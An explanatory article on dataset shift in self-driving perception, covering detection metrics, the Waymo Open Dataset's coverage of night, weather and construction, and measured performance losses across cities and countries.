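# Dataset shift in autonomous driving: time of day, location, weather and construction

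## What is dataset shift, and how does a self-driving car meet it?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. It matters for self-driving cars because their perception software, which identifies objects, their positions and the road layout from sensor data, learns from examples. People draw boxes around the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in recorded driving, and training adjusts a model until its boxes match theirs. The recordings cover some streets, hours and kinds of weather better than others, and the model may miss objects where coverage is thin.

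A self-driving car can meet dataset shift in several ways on the same city street. At noon, in dry weather, the camera images look like most of those in a typical training set. At night the images are darker and noisier, and headlights wash out parts of the frame, although the kerb and the crossing haven't moved. Rain puts drops on the lens and reflections on the road, and some laser pulses bounce off the water in the air. On another sunny day, a crew has closed the right lane with cones. The sensors work as well as they did at noon, but the painted lane line is still there, and a car that follows it will drive into the roadworks.

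The Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recorded by the Alphabet-owned robotaxi company Waymo, includes scenes like all four versions of the street. On the dataset's page, Waymo illustrates its diversity with downtown, suburban, daylight, night-time and construction scenes, "diverse weather", pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also says that the data are only a fraction of what trains its own driving system and do not reflect that system's full capabilities. Scores on the dataset therefore describe the performance of research models, not of Waymo's robotaxis.

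### From sensors to a driving decision

A camera records colour and fine detail, so it can pick up traffic lights, signs and lane paint, but a single image gives distance only indirectly. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. Radar works similarly with radio waves and measures distance and speed directly, but it gives a much coarser outline of the object. Most driving systems combine all three. The Waymo Open Dataset has data from five cameras and five LiDARs but no radar, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much radar would help when the other sensors degrade.

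Perception merges these streams into a list of objects with positions, sizes and headings. Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and controllers turn the wheel and press the brake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same chain as sense, understand, decide and act.

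An error at one stage of this chain can cause errors at the next. If perception misses a pedestrian, prediction doesn't estimate her path, and planning treats her patch of road as free. But if perception misses her in only one frame and detects her in the next, a tenth of a second later, the miss may make no difference to the drive. So a drop in a detection score is evidence of a problem in perception, but it doesn't measure how much danger the problem creates.

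### Scoring a detector

Detection means drawing a box around each object and naming its class. Researchers judge whether a predicted box is right by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, requires an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians.

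These thresholds are stricter than they look. For a car 4.73 metres long and 2.08 metres wide, the template size in the paper's baseline detector, a box of exactly the right size fails if it is off by about 83 centimetres lengthwise or 37 centimetres sideways. Each failed box also counts as two errors, a false detection and a missed object.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Suppose a street holds 100 pedestrians and a detector draws 90 pedestrian boxes, of which 80 are correct. Precision is then 89%, recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

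Each detection carries a confidence score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. A lower threshold finds more objects and lets in more false ones. Average precision (AP) sums up the whole range of thresholds in one number from 0 to 100:

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{precision(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

For each recall level r, the formula takes the best precision at that recall or higher, then averages these precisions over all levels from 0 to 1. If a detector finds at most 80% of the objects at any threshold, the last fifth of the recall range contributes nothing and AP cannot exceed 80. False detections also lower AP, so an AP of 60 does not mean that the detector misses 40% of objects.

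AP ignores which way an object faces, which a car needs to know to predict where the object will go. Sun and colleagues therefore introduced APH, which weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading. The paper prints this weight as the angle between predicted and true heading divided by π, but that is the heading error, and the accuracy is one minus it. A detection with a perfect heading counts fully, one that is 90 degrees off counts half, and a reversed one counts zero. The paper's 2019 baseline, now outdated as a measure of detectors, scored 63.3 AP and 62.8 APH for vehicles. The gap was much larger for pedestrians, at 62.1 AP and 50.2 APH, because a person offers far fewer clues to direction than a car does.

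In the single-frame 3D task, Sun and colleagues ignore every labelled object that has no LiDAR points on it, which matters a great deal in bad conditions. If heavy rain removed the last few points from a distant pedestrian, failing to detect her would not lower the score.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In this section, x is an input, such as a camera image or a point cloud, and y is the right answer, such as "pedestrian". p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is, given the input. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, defined dataset shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of x and y. Researchers kept using half a dozen names for the same ideas until Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view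 on dataset shift in classification*, proposed formal definitions of three types.

In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The standard driving example, which Hodge and colleagues also use, is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The pixels are different, but the correct label for an image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term "covariate shift" for problems where the input causes the answer, whereas on a street the pedestrian causes the image. According to the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the covariate shift assumption still holds if the input fully determines the answer. A dim but legible image meets this condition, but calling night a pure covariate shift becomes an approximation once the image is so dark that a coat and a bin bag look alike.

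In **label shift**, p(y) changes while each kind of object looks the way it always did. Sun and colleagues count 2.0 million pedestrian boxes in the San Francisco training scenes and 210,000 in a similar number of suburban ones. (These are boxes per frame, so one person who stays in view for a whole 20-second scene can account for 200 of them.)

Even if pedestrians look the same everywhere, their frequency matters because many inputs are ambiguous, and the best guess about an ambiguous input depends on what is common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all distant pedestrians produce a vague upright cluster of points, and so do a tenth of all distant posts. Such a cluster is a pedestrian 36% of the time where pedestrians make up 10% of these objects, and 77% of the time where they make up 40%. A detector that learned the first set of odds will report pedestrians too rarely where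 the second set applies.

In **concept shift**, the right answer for the same input changes. A painted line that marked the edge of the lane yesterday no longer does today, because cones have overridden it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest of the three types. Dive into Deep Learning partly explains why with an extreme case in which every label flips but the inputs stay the same, so the shift can't be detected from the inputs alone.

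Whether the cones produce a concept shift depends on what x includes. For a module that receives only the paint, or for a stored map of the lanes, the correct answer changes while the input stays the same, which is a concept shift. If a model receives the whole scene, including the cones, the correct answer for that scene hasn't changed, but such scenes are unusual. This second problem is much easier to fix with more data.

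Real conditions rarely fit just one definition. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), for instance, separately defines a mixed covariate shift, in which p(x) and p(y) both change while p(y|x) stays the same. Night on the example street mostly changes the inputs, though the number of people about probably changes too. Driving from a suburb to downtown changes how often objects appear and what surrounds them, with more people standing close together and partly hiding one another. Construction involves all three kinds of shift at once: workers and diggers are rare objects, barriers change how the road looks, and the markings lose their usual meaning.

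Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they considered dataset shift "impossible to solve" when the link between input and answer changes along with the frequencies. That seems right for arbitrary changes, about which nothing is known in advance, but changes on the road are more predictable. A pedestrian at night is still the size of a person and moves at walking speed, and cones follow conventions that a model can learn.

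### Shares, errors and what an average hides

A domain is a set of data recorded under one kind of condition, such as one city or one kind of weather. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat both the training data and the test data as mixtures of domains in different proportions. The average error over a mixture is the weighted average of the errors in its parts:

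overall error = sum over conditions of (share of condition) × (error in condition)

In another invented example, a detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night and 5% otherwise. If 10% of scenes are at night, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If the same detector moves unchanged to a service where 40% of scenes are at night, the rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

The 6.5% looks close to the daytime figure, and someone who saw only that number would have little reason to suspect that one pedestrian in five goes missing after dark. The sum even flatters the detector a little more than it seems to. A miss rate is a rate per pedestrian, so the shares should count pedestrians, and the example assumes that scenes are equally crowded by day and by night. If night scenes hold half as many people, a tenth of the scenes contributes only about a twentieth of the pedestrians,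 and the average falls to 5.8%. (AP does not decompose this way, because it ranks the detections from all conditions together.)

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses "hidden stratification" to mean wide variation in a model's performance across unlabelled subgroups, and argues for training to improve performance on the worst subgroup instead of the average. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies land use from satellite images and is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa.

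Part of a difference like that may arise because one domain is harder than another, whatever the training data. Night would be harder than noon even for a detector trained only on night images. A fairer measure of the domain gap is therefore how much worse a model trained in another domain performs in the test domain than a model trained there.

Engineers can reweight the training data when a condition is rare in it, but not when the condition is absent. Suppose night makes up 10% of the training data and 40% of the driving. Dive into Deep Learning recommends multiplying each example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, which gives each night example a weight of four and every other example a weight of two-thirds. If the training data contain no night, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and there are no night examples to weight. An absent condition is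 also easy to overlook, because if the test data lack it too, the average leaves it out and can look fine however badly the detector would do in that condition. When a condition has only a handful of examples, reweighting is possible, but the result depends heavily on a few scenes.

Not every shift lowers accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested two shifts on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, with a model that only had to report which of nine kinds of object appeared in an image. Accuracy was 87.1% on a mix of daytime and other images and 89.7% on images without daylight. A model trained on images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.

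The night result is weaker evidence than it appears, because about half of the training images were non-daytime, so night was not rare. Koh and colleagues also suggest that the task was easy, since recognising tail lights at night is simpler than drawing an accurate box around the car. They point to earlier work that did find worse performance at night on detection and segmentation. Still, the experiment is a good reason to measure whether performance drops instead of assuming that it does.

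### Leaving a condition out

A company whose detector does badly in some condition can improve the detector or keep the car out of that condition. Engineers call the resulting limits the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the SAE J3016 standard in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a feature for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, on roads with good markings and no construction.

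Excluding a condition sets its share in the formula to zero, so its error no longer counts. If the illustrative fleet that does 40% of its driving at night stopped operating at night, its miss rate would fall from 11% to 5%, but it would lose that 40% of its driving. Under safety guidance from the University of York, developers who cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict those conditions further. A restriction can take effect the same day, whereas learning a condition takes data, which are slow to collect for dangerous or infrequent conditions.

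After one of its empty cars met a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo narrowed its vehicles' approved scope of operation that same day to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on a permanent fix, Fox Business reported in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Regulators can also shrink the domain. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. On 23 November it also paused its whole Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms and described the pause as part of operating responsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Waymo pauses service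 ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

The ODD describes the conditions a car is designed for, and the training data may not cover all of them. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its ODD, but a European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, and the model may still fail on that sign. Excluding a condition from the ODD also works only if someone recognises the condition in time. A storm forecast gives an operator hours of notice, but a crew can close a lane between one trip and the next. In the April flood, the car did detect water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going.

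## Which driving conditions does the Waymo Open Dataset contain?

To measure how much worse a detector performs at night or near roadworks, researchers need recordings of those conditions and a way to find them. The Waymo Open Dataset provides both for only some conditions. It has three parts. The Perception Dataset, which detection research relies on, contains full sensor recordings with labelled objects. The Motion Dataset, used in prediction research, contains the paths of road users. The End-to-End Driving Dataset, released in 2025, contains camera recordings of rare situations.

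### What a scene records

Each scene in the Perception Dataset lasts 20 seconds, with ten frames per second. Five cameras cover the front and sides of the car, but not the rear. Before release, Sun and colleagues cut off the LiDAR data at 75 metres for the top sensor and 20 metres for the other four, and they shrank and cropped the camera images. Research models therefore use poorer data than the cars collected, which is another reason not to treat their scores as measures of how Waymo's robotaxis perform.

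Trained annotators drew bounding boxes by hand around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs in the LiDAR data, and separately around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images. Each type of sensor has around 12 million boxes, which count an object again in every frame where it is labeled. The 67,000 cyclist boxes in the LiDAR data belong to only 620 tracked cyclists, compared with 23,000 tracked pedestrians. If cyclists were as common by night as by day, about 60 of those 620 would appear at night.

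The first release, in August 2019, formed the core of the current 1,000 training and validation segments. According to Waymo's release history, the company added 150 test segments in March 2020, along with 800 segments for research on domain adaptation (adjusting a model to a new domain with few or no labels from it). In April 2022 it added 80 more for a challenge on camera-only detection, bringing the total to 2,030. Later updates added maps, corrections and new kinds of label, but no new driving segments. Waymo lists 3D boxes for only 1,200 of the segments.

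The Motion Dataset has 574 hours of driving, far more than the original Perception Dataset, and adds Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle. It is poorly suited to studying detection, because its bounding boxes come from a model trained on the Perception Dataset and Waymo released numerical summaries of the camera images instead of the images.

### Places and hours

Waymo shows eight driving conditions on the dataset's page, including downtown and diverse weather, but doesn't give the share of the data that each makes up. Sun and colleagues give scene counts for place and time of day. The table lists these counts with percentages added.

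| Condition | Training scenes | Share of training | Validation scenes | Share of validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 286 | 35.8% | 93 | 46.0% |
| Mountain View | 103 | 12.9% | 21 | 10.4% |
| San Francisco | 409 | 51.3% | 88 | 43.6% |
| Day | 646 | 81.0% | 160 | 79.2% |
| Night | 79 | 9.9% | 23 | 11.4% |
| Dawn | 73 | 9.1% | 19 | 9.4% |

Night scenes are uncommon in the dataset. The training set has 79, totaling 26 minutes of driving, and the validation set has 23, totaling less than eight minutes. Engineers can give night scenes more weight in training. Frames from the same scene show mostly the same objects, so a night score on the validation set depends on 23 short drives, and one crowded crossing could change the score noticeably.

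Sun and colleagues count scenes by location and by time of day separately, so their table doesn't show how many of the night scenes come from San Francisco. That city supplies half of the training scenes but about nine in ten of the pedestrian boxes. If the night scenes came mostly from one city, comparing night with day would partly mean comparing cities. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of darkness have to match day and night scenes by city themselves.

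The Waymo Open Dataset covers 76 square kilometres, measured as the area within 75 metres of the cars' routes. By the same measure, nuScenes, another widely used dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, covers 5. These figures don't reflect the variety of driving conditions, because repeating a noon drive at midnight in the rain adds no new area.

### Weather and construction

There is no such table for weather, though Sun and colleagues hoped to add "different weather conditions" later. The scene metadata have a weather field, but over 99% of the original frames count as dry. In a set of 1,000 scenes, that leaves at most about ten scenes' worth of any other weather. The LiDAR data could still help identify weather because they record the strength and elongation of each returned pulse. Elongation is how far the pulse stretches beyond its normal width, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments,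 a weak, highly stretched return was a strong sign of dust, fog or rain.

Most of the dataset's rain is in the 800 segments added in 2020. Waymo's *Domain Adaptation* describes these segments as coming from a new location, with only some of them labeled. The location is Kirkland, near Seattle, where the recordings are mostly rainy. A drop in a model's performance from the original segments to these could therefore come from either the new location or the rain.

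Construction is even harder to find. The box labels have no separate class for cones, barriers or diggers, so the standard detection task doesn't score them separately. In 2022, Waymo added a class for cones to the segmentation labels, which classify individual LiDAR points or image pixels. Waymo lists no Perception Dataset tag that marks a whole scene as construction.

A researcher could search the segmentation labels for cones to find construction zones, but the results would be approximate, because a single cone may mark a pothole and a crew may close a lane with barriers alone. The image segmentation labels also cover only 100,000 camera images, about one in twenty.

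Other driving datasets are uneven in the same way. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) found that temporary changes to the road are "rarely explicitly annotated" in them, and that their makers describe the weather only in general terms, if at all. Weather is easier to fill in afterwards, because the time and place of a recording are enough to get a rough estimate from Open-Meteo, a service that derives past weather from meteorological models. Permanent roads are in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, but Kroth and colleagues know of no comparable database for temporary changes.

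Overall ratings of diversity can hide such gaps. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) covered 265 datasets and rated the environmental diversity of the perception datasets by weather, time of day, type of driving scene and number of places. It did not rate construction separately. When a dataset's makers claimed diverse conditions, such as "diverse weather", but gave no breakdown, the survey assigned the median value.

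### Rare situations in the End-to-End Driving Dataset

End-to-end driving uses one model to turn sensor data directly into a path, instead of separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Waymo built its dataset for this approach around unusual events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, recorded without LiDAR by eight cameras that together cover every direction. (The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 such segments come to about 22.) When Waymo (2025) announced the dataset, it stressed that it remains committed to using several kinds of sensor for real driving, so the camera-only task doesn't reflect how its own cars work.

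Xu and colleagues searched for the events in a large archive of driving logs that software had already labelled with objects, tracks and map features. They used rules to pick out candidate situations and Gemini, Google's language model, to find unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, 6,888 miles met the criteria. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* puts the frequency at under 0.003%, but the mileage supports the higher figure.

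Each segment belongs to one of eleven categories. One is construction, a scene-level tag that the Perception Dataset lacks. The others are intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, debris and animals, special vehicles, a hand-picked "Spotlight" group and everything else. A segment counts as construction if roadworks closed a road and changed the car's route, if someone in uniform was directing traffic, or if the works had left the road surface in an abnormal state. An uneventful drive past a row of cones probably wouldn't qualify. The category therefore contains difficult construction scenes, and its size doesn't measure how often cars encounter roadworks.

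The gaps in this dataset are nearly the reverse of those in the Perception Dataset. It tags construction, but Xu and colleagues replaced the city names with letters and give no counts by light or weather. The dataset does include night scenes and bad weather. The paper mentions a snowy street, the debris category includes flooded roads, and the preview clips in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* show a deer at night. A researcher who wanted all the night scenes would have to look through the images to find them.

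Models that enter the benchmark predict the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already graded three possible paths for each test moment from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If the model's path stays close enough to a graded path, it receives that path's grade, s. Beyond the allowed distance the score shrinks to

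s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the deviation divided by the allowance, taking whichever is worse of the error along the road and the error to the side. Above about 40 km/h, the allowance three seconds ahead is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4.

The penalty is steep enough that a path with d = 1.4 at both moments gets the minimum score of 4, even if its nearest reference was rated 10, since 10 × 0.1^0.4 is about 4. A path that turns the wrong way also gets a 4, so a low score is a poor measure of how dangerous the mistake was.

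The vision-language model in *HMVLM* (2025) scored 8.67 on construction, its best category, and 6.73 on Spotlight, its worst. It scored 7.39 on cyclists and averaged 7.74 over all eleven categories. The paper attributes the high construction score to the clearly structured context. That may be part of the reason, but I would not conclude from this score that construction is easy.

The dataset has no ordinary driving for comparison. The model also receives the car's recent motion, and Xu and colleagues told annotators to choose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to react. If the car is already slowing for cones, the model can infer part of the answer from that motion without using the image. Xu and colleagues cite work on nuScenes in which continuing the past motion did well without camera images.

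Scores differ much less between the leading models than between categories. *Poutine* (2025) won that year's challenge with 7.99, and in January 2026 *FROST-Drive* (2026) listed six leading methods between 7.74 and 8.04, led by RAP. Before its last stage of training, the Poutine model scored 8.12 on the validation segments, nearly matching Waymo's expert reference. The overall average can't separate models much further, so category scores are more useful for finding weaknesses. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

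All these scores come from fixed recordings, in which nobody reacts to the path the model chose. In a partial check described in the supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), Waymo's researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it. The raters' preferred path was also the best in the simulator 82% of the time. Choosing by distance from the recorded path, the usual measure, picked the simulator's best path only 51% of the time. The raters' judgement was therefore fairly reliable, but the test doesn't show how a model would cope over a whole drive as its own errors accumulate.

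### Differences that no label records

Labels only cover the differences that someone thought to record. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding others automatically. The method crops individual objects, such as pedestrians, from two sets of images. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model looks at a fresh sample of 20 crops from each set and describes ten possible differences. A second model then checks every description against all the crops and ranks them by how well they separate the two sets.

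Truetsch and colleagues applied this to images of pedestrians from Boston and Singapore in the nuScenes family of datasets, split only by city. Five of the eight top-ranked differences involved construction, such as people in work vests, and the team confirmed all eight using annotations and outside sources. Someone testing a detector on the same split could easily attribute errors caused by construction workers to the change of city. San Francisco and Phoenix may well differ in similar ways that the counts of places and hours don't show.

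The method is much less reliable for rare things. On test pairs with known differences, built from the annotations of Waymo's dataset and two others, its first answer scored 56% and the best of its top five scored 78%. Accuracy held up while at least half of the images came from the sets that differed, then dropped quickly as the researchers added more unrelated images. In nuImages, the camera-image dataset that supplied the pedestrians, only 42 of 784,444 vehicle labels are ambulances. The method would almost certainly miss a difference that rare, even though a car has to recognise ambulances.

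## How much does detection lose between downtown, the suburbs and a new city?

Sun and colleagues used the Waymo Open Dataset to measure how much accuracy a detector loses when it moves between San Francisco and the suburbs. They treated Phoenix and Mountain View as one suburban domain and trained three versions of the same detector, one on San Francisco scenes, one on suburban scenes and one on both. They tested each version on validation scenes from both domains. Waymo's cars carried the same kinds of sensors everywhere, so a change of sensor doesn't explain the results.

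The detector is the paper's 2019 baseline, PointPillars, which uses only LiDAR. It divides the ground around the car into squares 33 centimetres wide, summarises the laser points above each square, and searches the resulting map for objects as it would an overhead image. Its scores are outdated, but the differences between them are still informative. The scores are APH at LEVEL_2, the dataset's harder setting, which counts objects with five or fewer laser points as well as the easier ones.

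| Object | Tested in | Trained on both | Trained in the test domain | Trained in the other domain | Domain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Suburbs | 45.3 | 44.0 | 36.7 | 7.3 |
| Vehicles | San Francisco | 50.3 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| Pedestrians | Suburbs | 25.7 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians | San Francisco | 46.0 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 17.9 |

Each figure in the last column measures the domain gap by comparing two detectors on the same test scenes, because comparing one detector in two places gives misleading answers. The San Francisco detector scores 49.2 on vehicles in San Francisco and 36.7 in the suburbs, a loss of 12.5 points. But the detector trained in the suburbs scores only 44.0 there, so local training data would have recovered just 7.3 of those points. The suburban detector loses only 1.5 points on vehicles when tested in San Francisco, but it scores 6.7 points below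 the San Francisco detector there. For pedestrians, the suburban detector scores 9.1 points higher in San Francisco than in the suburbs, but still 17.9 points below the San Francisco detector.

The drops that Sun and colleagues report in the text differ slightly from those calculated from the table. They put the vehicle gaps at 8.0 and 7.6 points and the pedestrian gap in San Francisco at 19.8. They say that adding suburban scenes to the San Francisco training set lowers the San Francisco pedestrian score by 2.4 points, but the table's scores give a drop of 1.6. Another version of the paper has scores that match the text exactly, so they probably revised the scores without updating the text. In that version, the San Francisco detector scores higher than the suburban one on suburban pedestrians, 24.5 to 23.4. The 0.7-point gap in the table is therefore too small to count as a difference in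 either direction.

### Scarce pedestrians or different streets

Moving a detector between San Francisco and the suburbs lowers vehicle detection by about seven points in either direction, but it lowers pedestrian detection a lot in one direction and hardly at all in the other. A likely reason is the number of training examples. San Francisco's training scenes contain 2.0 million pedestrian boxes, about 24 per frame, while the suburban scenes contain 210,000, fewer than three per frame. The vehicle counts are much closer, at 2.9 million and 1.9 million.

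A detector trained on so few pedestrians would probably be weak anywhere, and the suburban one scores only 20.6 even in the suburbs. The San Francisco detector did about as well there, despite being trained in a different place, and it had almost ten times as many examples. The scores for combined training fit this explanation, since adding San Francisco scenes raises the suburban pedestrian score by 5.1 points, while adding suburban scenes doesn't help in San Francisco.

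The streets also differ, though, and suburban training data contains few crowds like those downtown. Replacing San Francisco data with suburban data changes both the location and the number of pedestrians, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A separate experiment by Sun and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of training data alone can reduce detection. They trained the detector on a random tenth of all the training scenes and then on the full set. Pedestrian APH was 27.8 with a tenth of the data and 43.6 with all of it, a difference of 15.8 points with no systematic change of place. The San Francisco gap in the same version of the paper is 19.8 points. The suburbs hold about a tenth of all the pedestrian boxes, so the shortage could plausibly account for most of that gap. I would treat 15.8 as a high estimate, though, because a random tenth of the scenes also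 covers far fewer streets and hours than the suburban training set, which is nearly half of the data.

Researchers could separate the two causes by training another detector on a San Francisco sample with only as many pedestrians as the suburban sample, then testing it in San Francisco alongside the other two. The gap between the full and reduced San Francisco detectors would show the effect of having fewer pedestrians to train on, and the remaining gap to the suburban detector would show the effect of location. For example, if the reduced detector scored 36 (an invented figure), scarcity would account for 11.6 of the 17.9 points and location for 6.3.

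Keeping every tenth San Francisco scene would match the number of boxes but leave only about 40 scenes, so the detector would also train on fewer streets. A better sample would keep most of the scenes and remove most of the people from them. Researchers would have to delete each removed person's laser points along with the label, or the detector would learn to treat people as background. They should also match the number of distinct people, not just of boxes, and repeat the draw several times in case one sample is unusually easy to learn from.

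### Trained in Germany, tested in the United States

Cars differ less between San Francisco and Phoenix than between Germany and the United States. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the LiDAR detector PointRCNN on each of five driving datasets and tested it on all of them. The five included Waymo's dataset and KITTI, which contains only clear daytime driving around Karlsruhe, Germany.

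On the easiest cases in Waymo's data, unobstructed cars within 30 metres, the detector trained on Waymo's scenes had an average precision (AP) of 85.3 and the one trained on KITTI had 11.9. The drop was about as large in the other direction. On KITTI, the Waymo-trained detector scored 13.1 and the KITTI-trained one 82.5. These scores are from 2020 and the detector is no longer current, but Wang and colleagues did find an explanation for the drop.

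Wang and colleagues first relaxed the IoU threshold for counting a box as correct. On KITTI, the scores of detectors trained elsewhere rose immediately, and below a threshold of 0.4 they were about as high as the local detector's. So these detectors were finding the cars but drawing the boxes badly. Wang and colleagues then changed each detected box to the car's true size, keeping its position and heading, which raised the KITTI detector's AP on Waymo's cars from 11.9 to 77.1.

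The average labelled car is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI, and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 in Waymo's data. Suppose a detector puts a box of the average KITTI size at the exact centre of an average Waymo car, pointing the right way. The small box lies entirely inside the large one, so its IoU is the ratio of their volumes:

IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) ≈ 9.6 / 18.1 ≈ 0.53

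The box fails the 0.7 threshold although its position is perfect, so an AP of 11.9 doesn't mean that the car would drive into nine out of ten vehicles. A LiDAR usually sees a car from one side only, and the detector has to guess the car's full length based on the cars in its training data. The planner would still receive boxes about 90 centimetres too short, which could matter when it judges whether a gap is clear.

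Wang and colleagues calculated the difference in average car size between the two places. They added it to every labelled box in the German training scenes, stretched the laser points inside each box to fit, and trained the detector a little further on these altered scenes. This method, which they called statistical normalisation, needs no labelled scenes from the new place, only average dimensions. It raised the AP on Waymo's cars from 11.9 to 53.3, recovering a bit more than half of the gap. Adding the difference to the detector's predicted boxes reached only 16.2, because the detector had already enlarged them slightly for the bigger cars, so the addition made them too big. Using ten labelled scenes from the new place worked better, reaching 70.9.

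In sales records from the two countries, American cars are on average 75 centimetres longer, close to the 78-centimetre difference between KITTI and the other four datasets. But they are only 14 centimetres wider in the sales records, compared with 37 in the datasets. Labelling probably explains some of this discrepancy. Waymo, for example, puts trucks and buses in the same class as cars, which makes its average "car" bigger. The correction worked slightly less well with sales figures than with dataset averages, but still gave a notable improvement.

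Car size explains much less of the loss inside the United States, where statistical normalisation helped less and sometimes made the scores worse. A detector trained on the ride-hailing company Lyft's data from around Palo Alto scored 64.7 on Waymo's easy cases, 20.6 points below the local detector. Lyft's average car has 85% of the volume of Waymo's, so the same calculation gives an IoU well above the threshold. Palo Alto also borders Mountain View, one of Waymo's three cities. Much of the 20.6-point loss must therefore have causes other than car size or distance.

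The sensors are one likely cause. *3DLabelProp* (2025) divides the shifts that affect LiDAR into changes in how objects look, in what the scene contains and in the sensor itself. A test across datasets usually changes all three. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Waymo's LiDARs put about ten times as many points on a car as the one in nuScenes. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes part of the poor transfer between datasets to detectors becoming biased towards the sampling pattern of the LiDAR they trained on. Using cameras doesn't remove the problem. In a benchmark for camera-based detection, *MAGneT-3D* (2026) finds that the positions of labelled objects around the car follow clearly different patterns in four datasets. Tests across datasets are useful for anyone who wants to reuse a model on another company's data, but they overstate how much detection would worsen if a company drove its own cars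 in another city.

### Signs, signals and the side of the road

A warning sign is usually a yellow diamond in the United States and a red-bordered triangle in Europe, so a detector trained in one place may fail to recognise the other's signs. Once it has learned them, their meaning is straightforward. Local traffic rules are harder to handle because they can change what the car should do. After stopping at a red light, a driver may turn right in most of the United States but generally not in New York City. The light looks the same in both places, so for a model that doesn't know which city it is in, this is a concept shift.

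The side of the road on which traffic drives is the largest difference of this kind. The nuScenes dataset is convenient for studying it because the same kind of car recorded in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and in Singapore, where it keeps left. The standard split includes both cities in training and testing, so it can't measure how much detection loses from one to the other. *CityGen* (2026) therefore proposes training on Singapore alone and testing on Boston, with a model trained on both cities as the reference. The reference model also gets more training data, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of location from the effect of more data.

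*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports the opposite move, from Boston to Singapore, for SparseDrive, a model that plans the car's path from camera images. After training on Boston alone, the model planned paths that were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. The share of planned paths that hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Some of the increase may reflect harder streets, because the paper has no Singapore-trained model for comparison. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. *RoCA* (2025) gives SparseDrive a baseline error of 0.544 metres on the same move, about half the error in the 2026 paper.

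*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a simulated example with a driving policy, the part of a system that chooses its actions. The policy had trained in Singapore, and in Boston it kept to the left, the wrong side of the road. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars the policy controlled had collided and none had reached its goal. After the policy was adapted to Boston, all four cars kept right and arrived safely.

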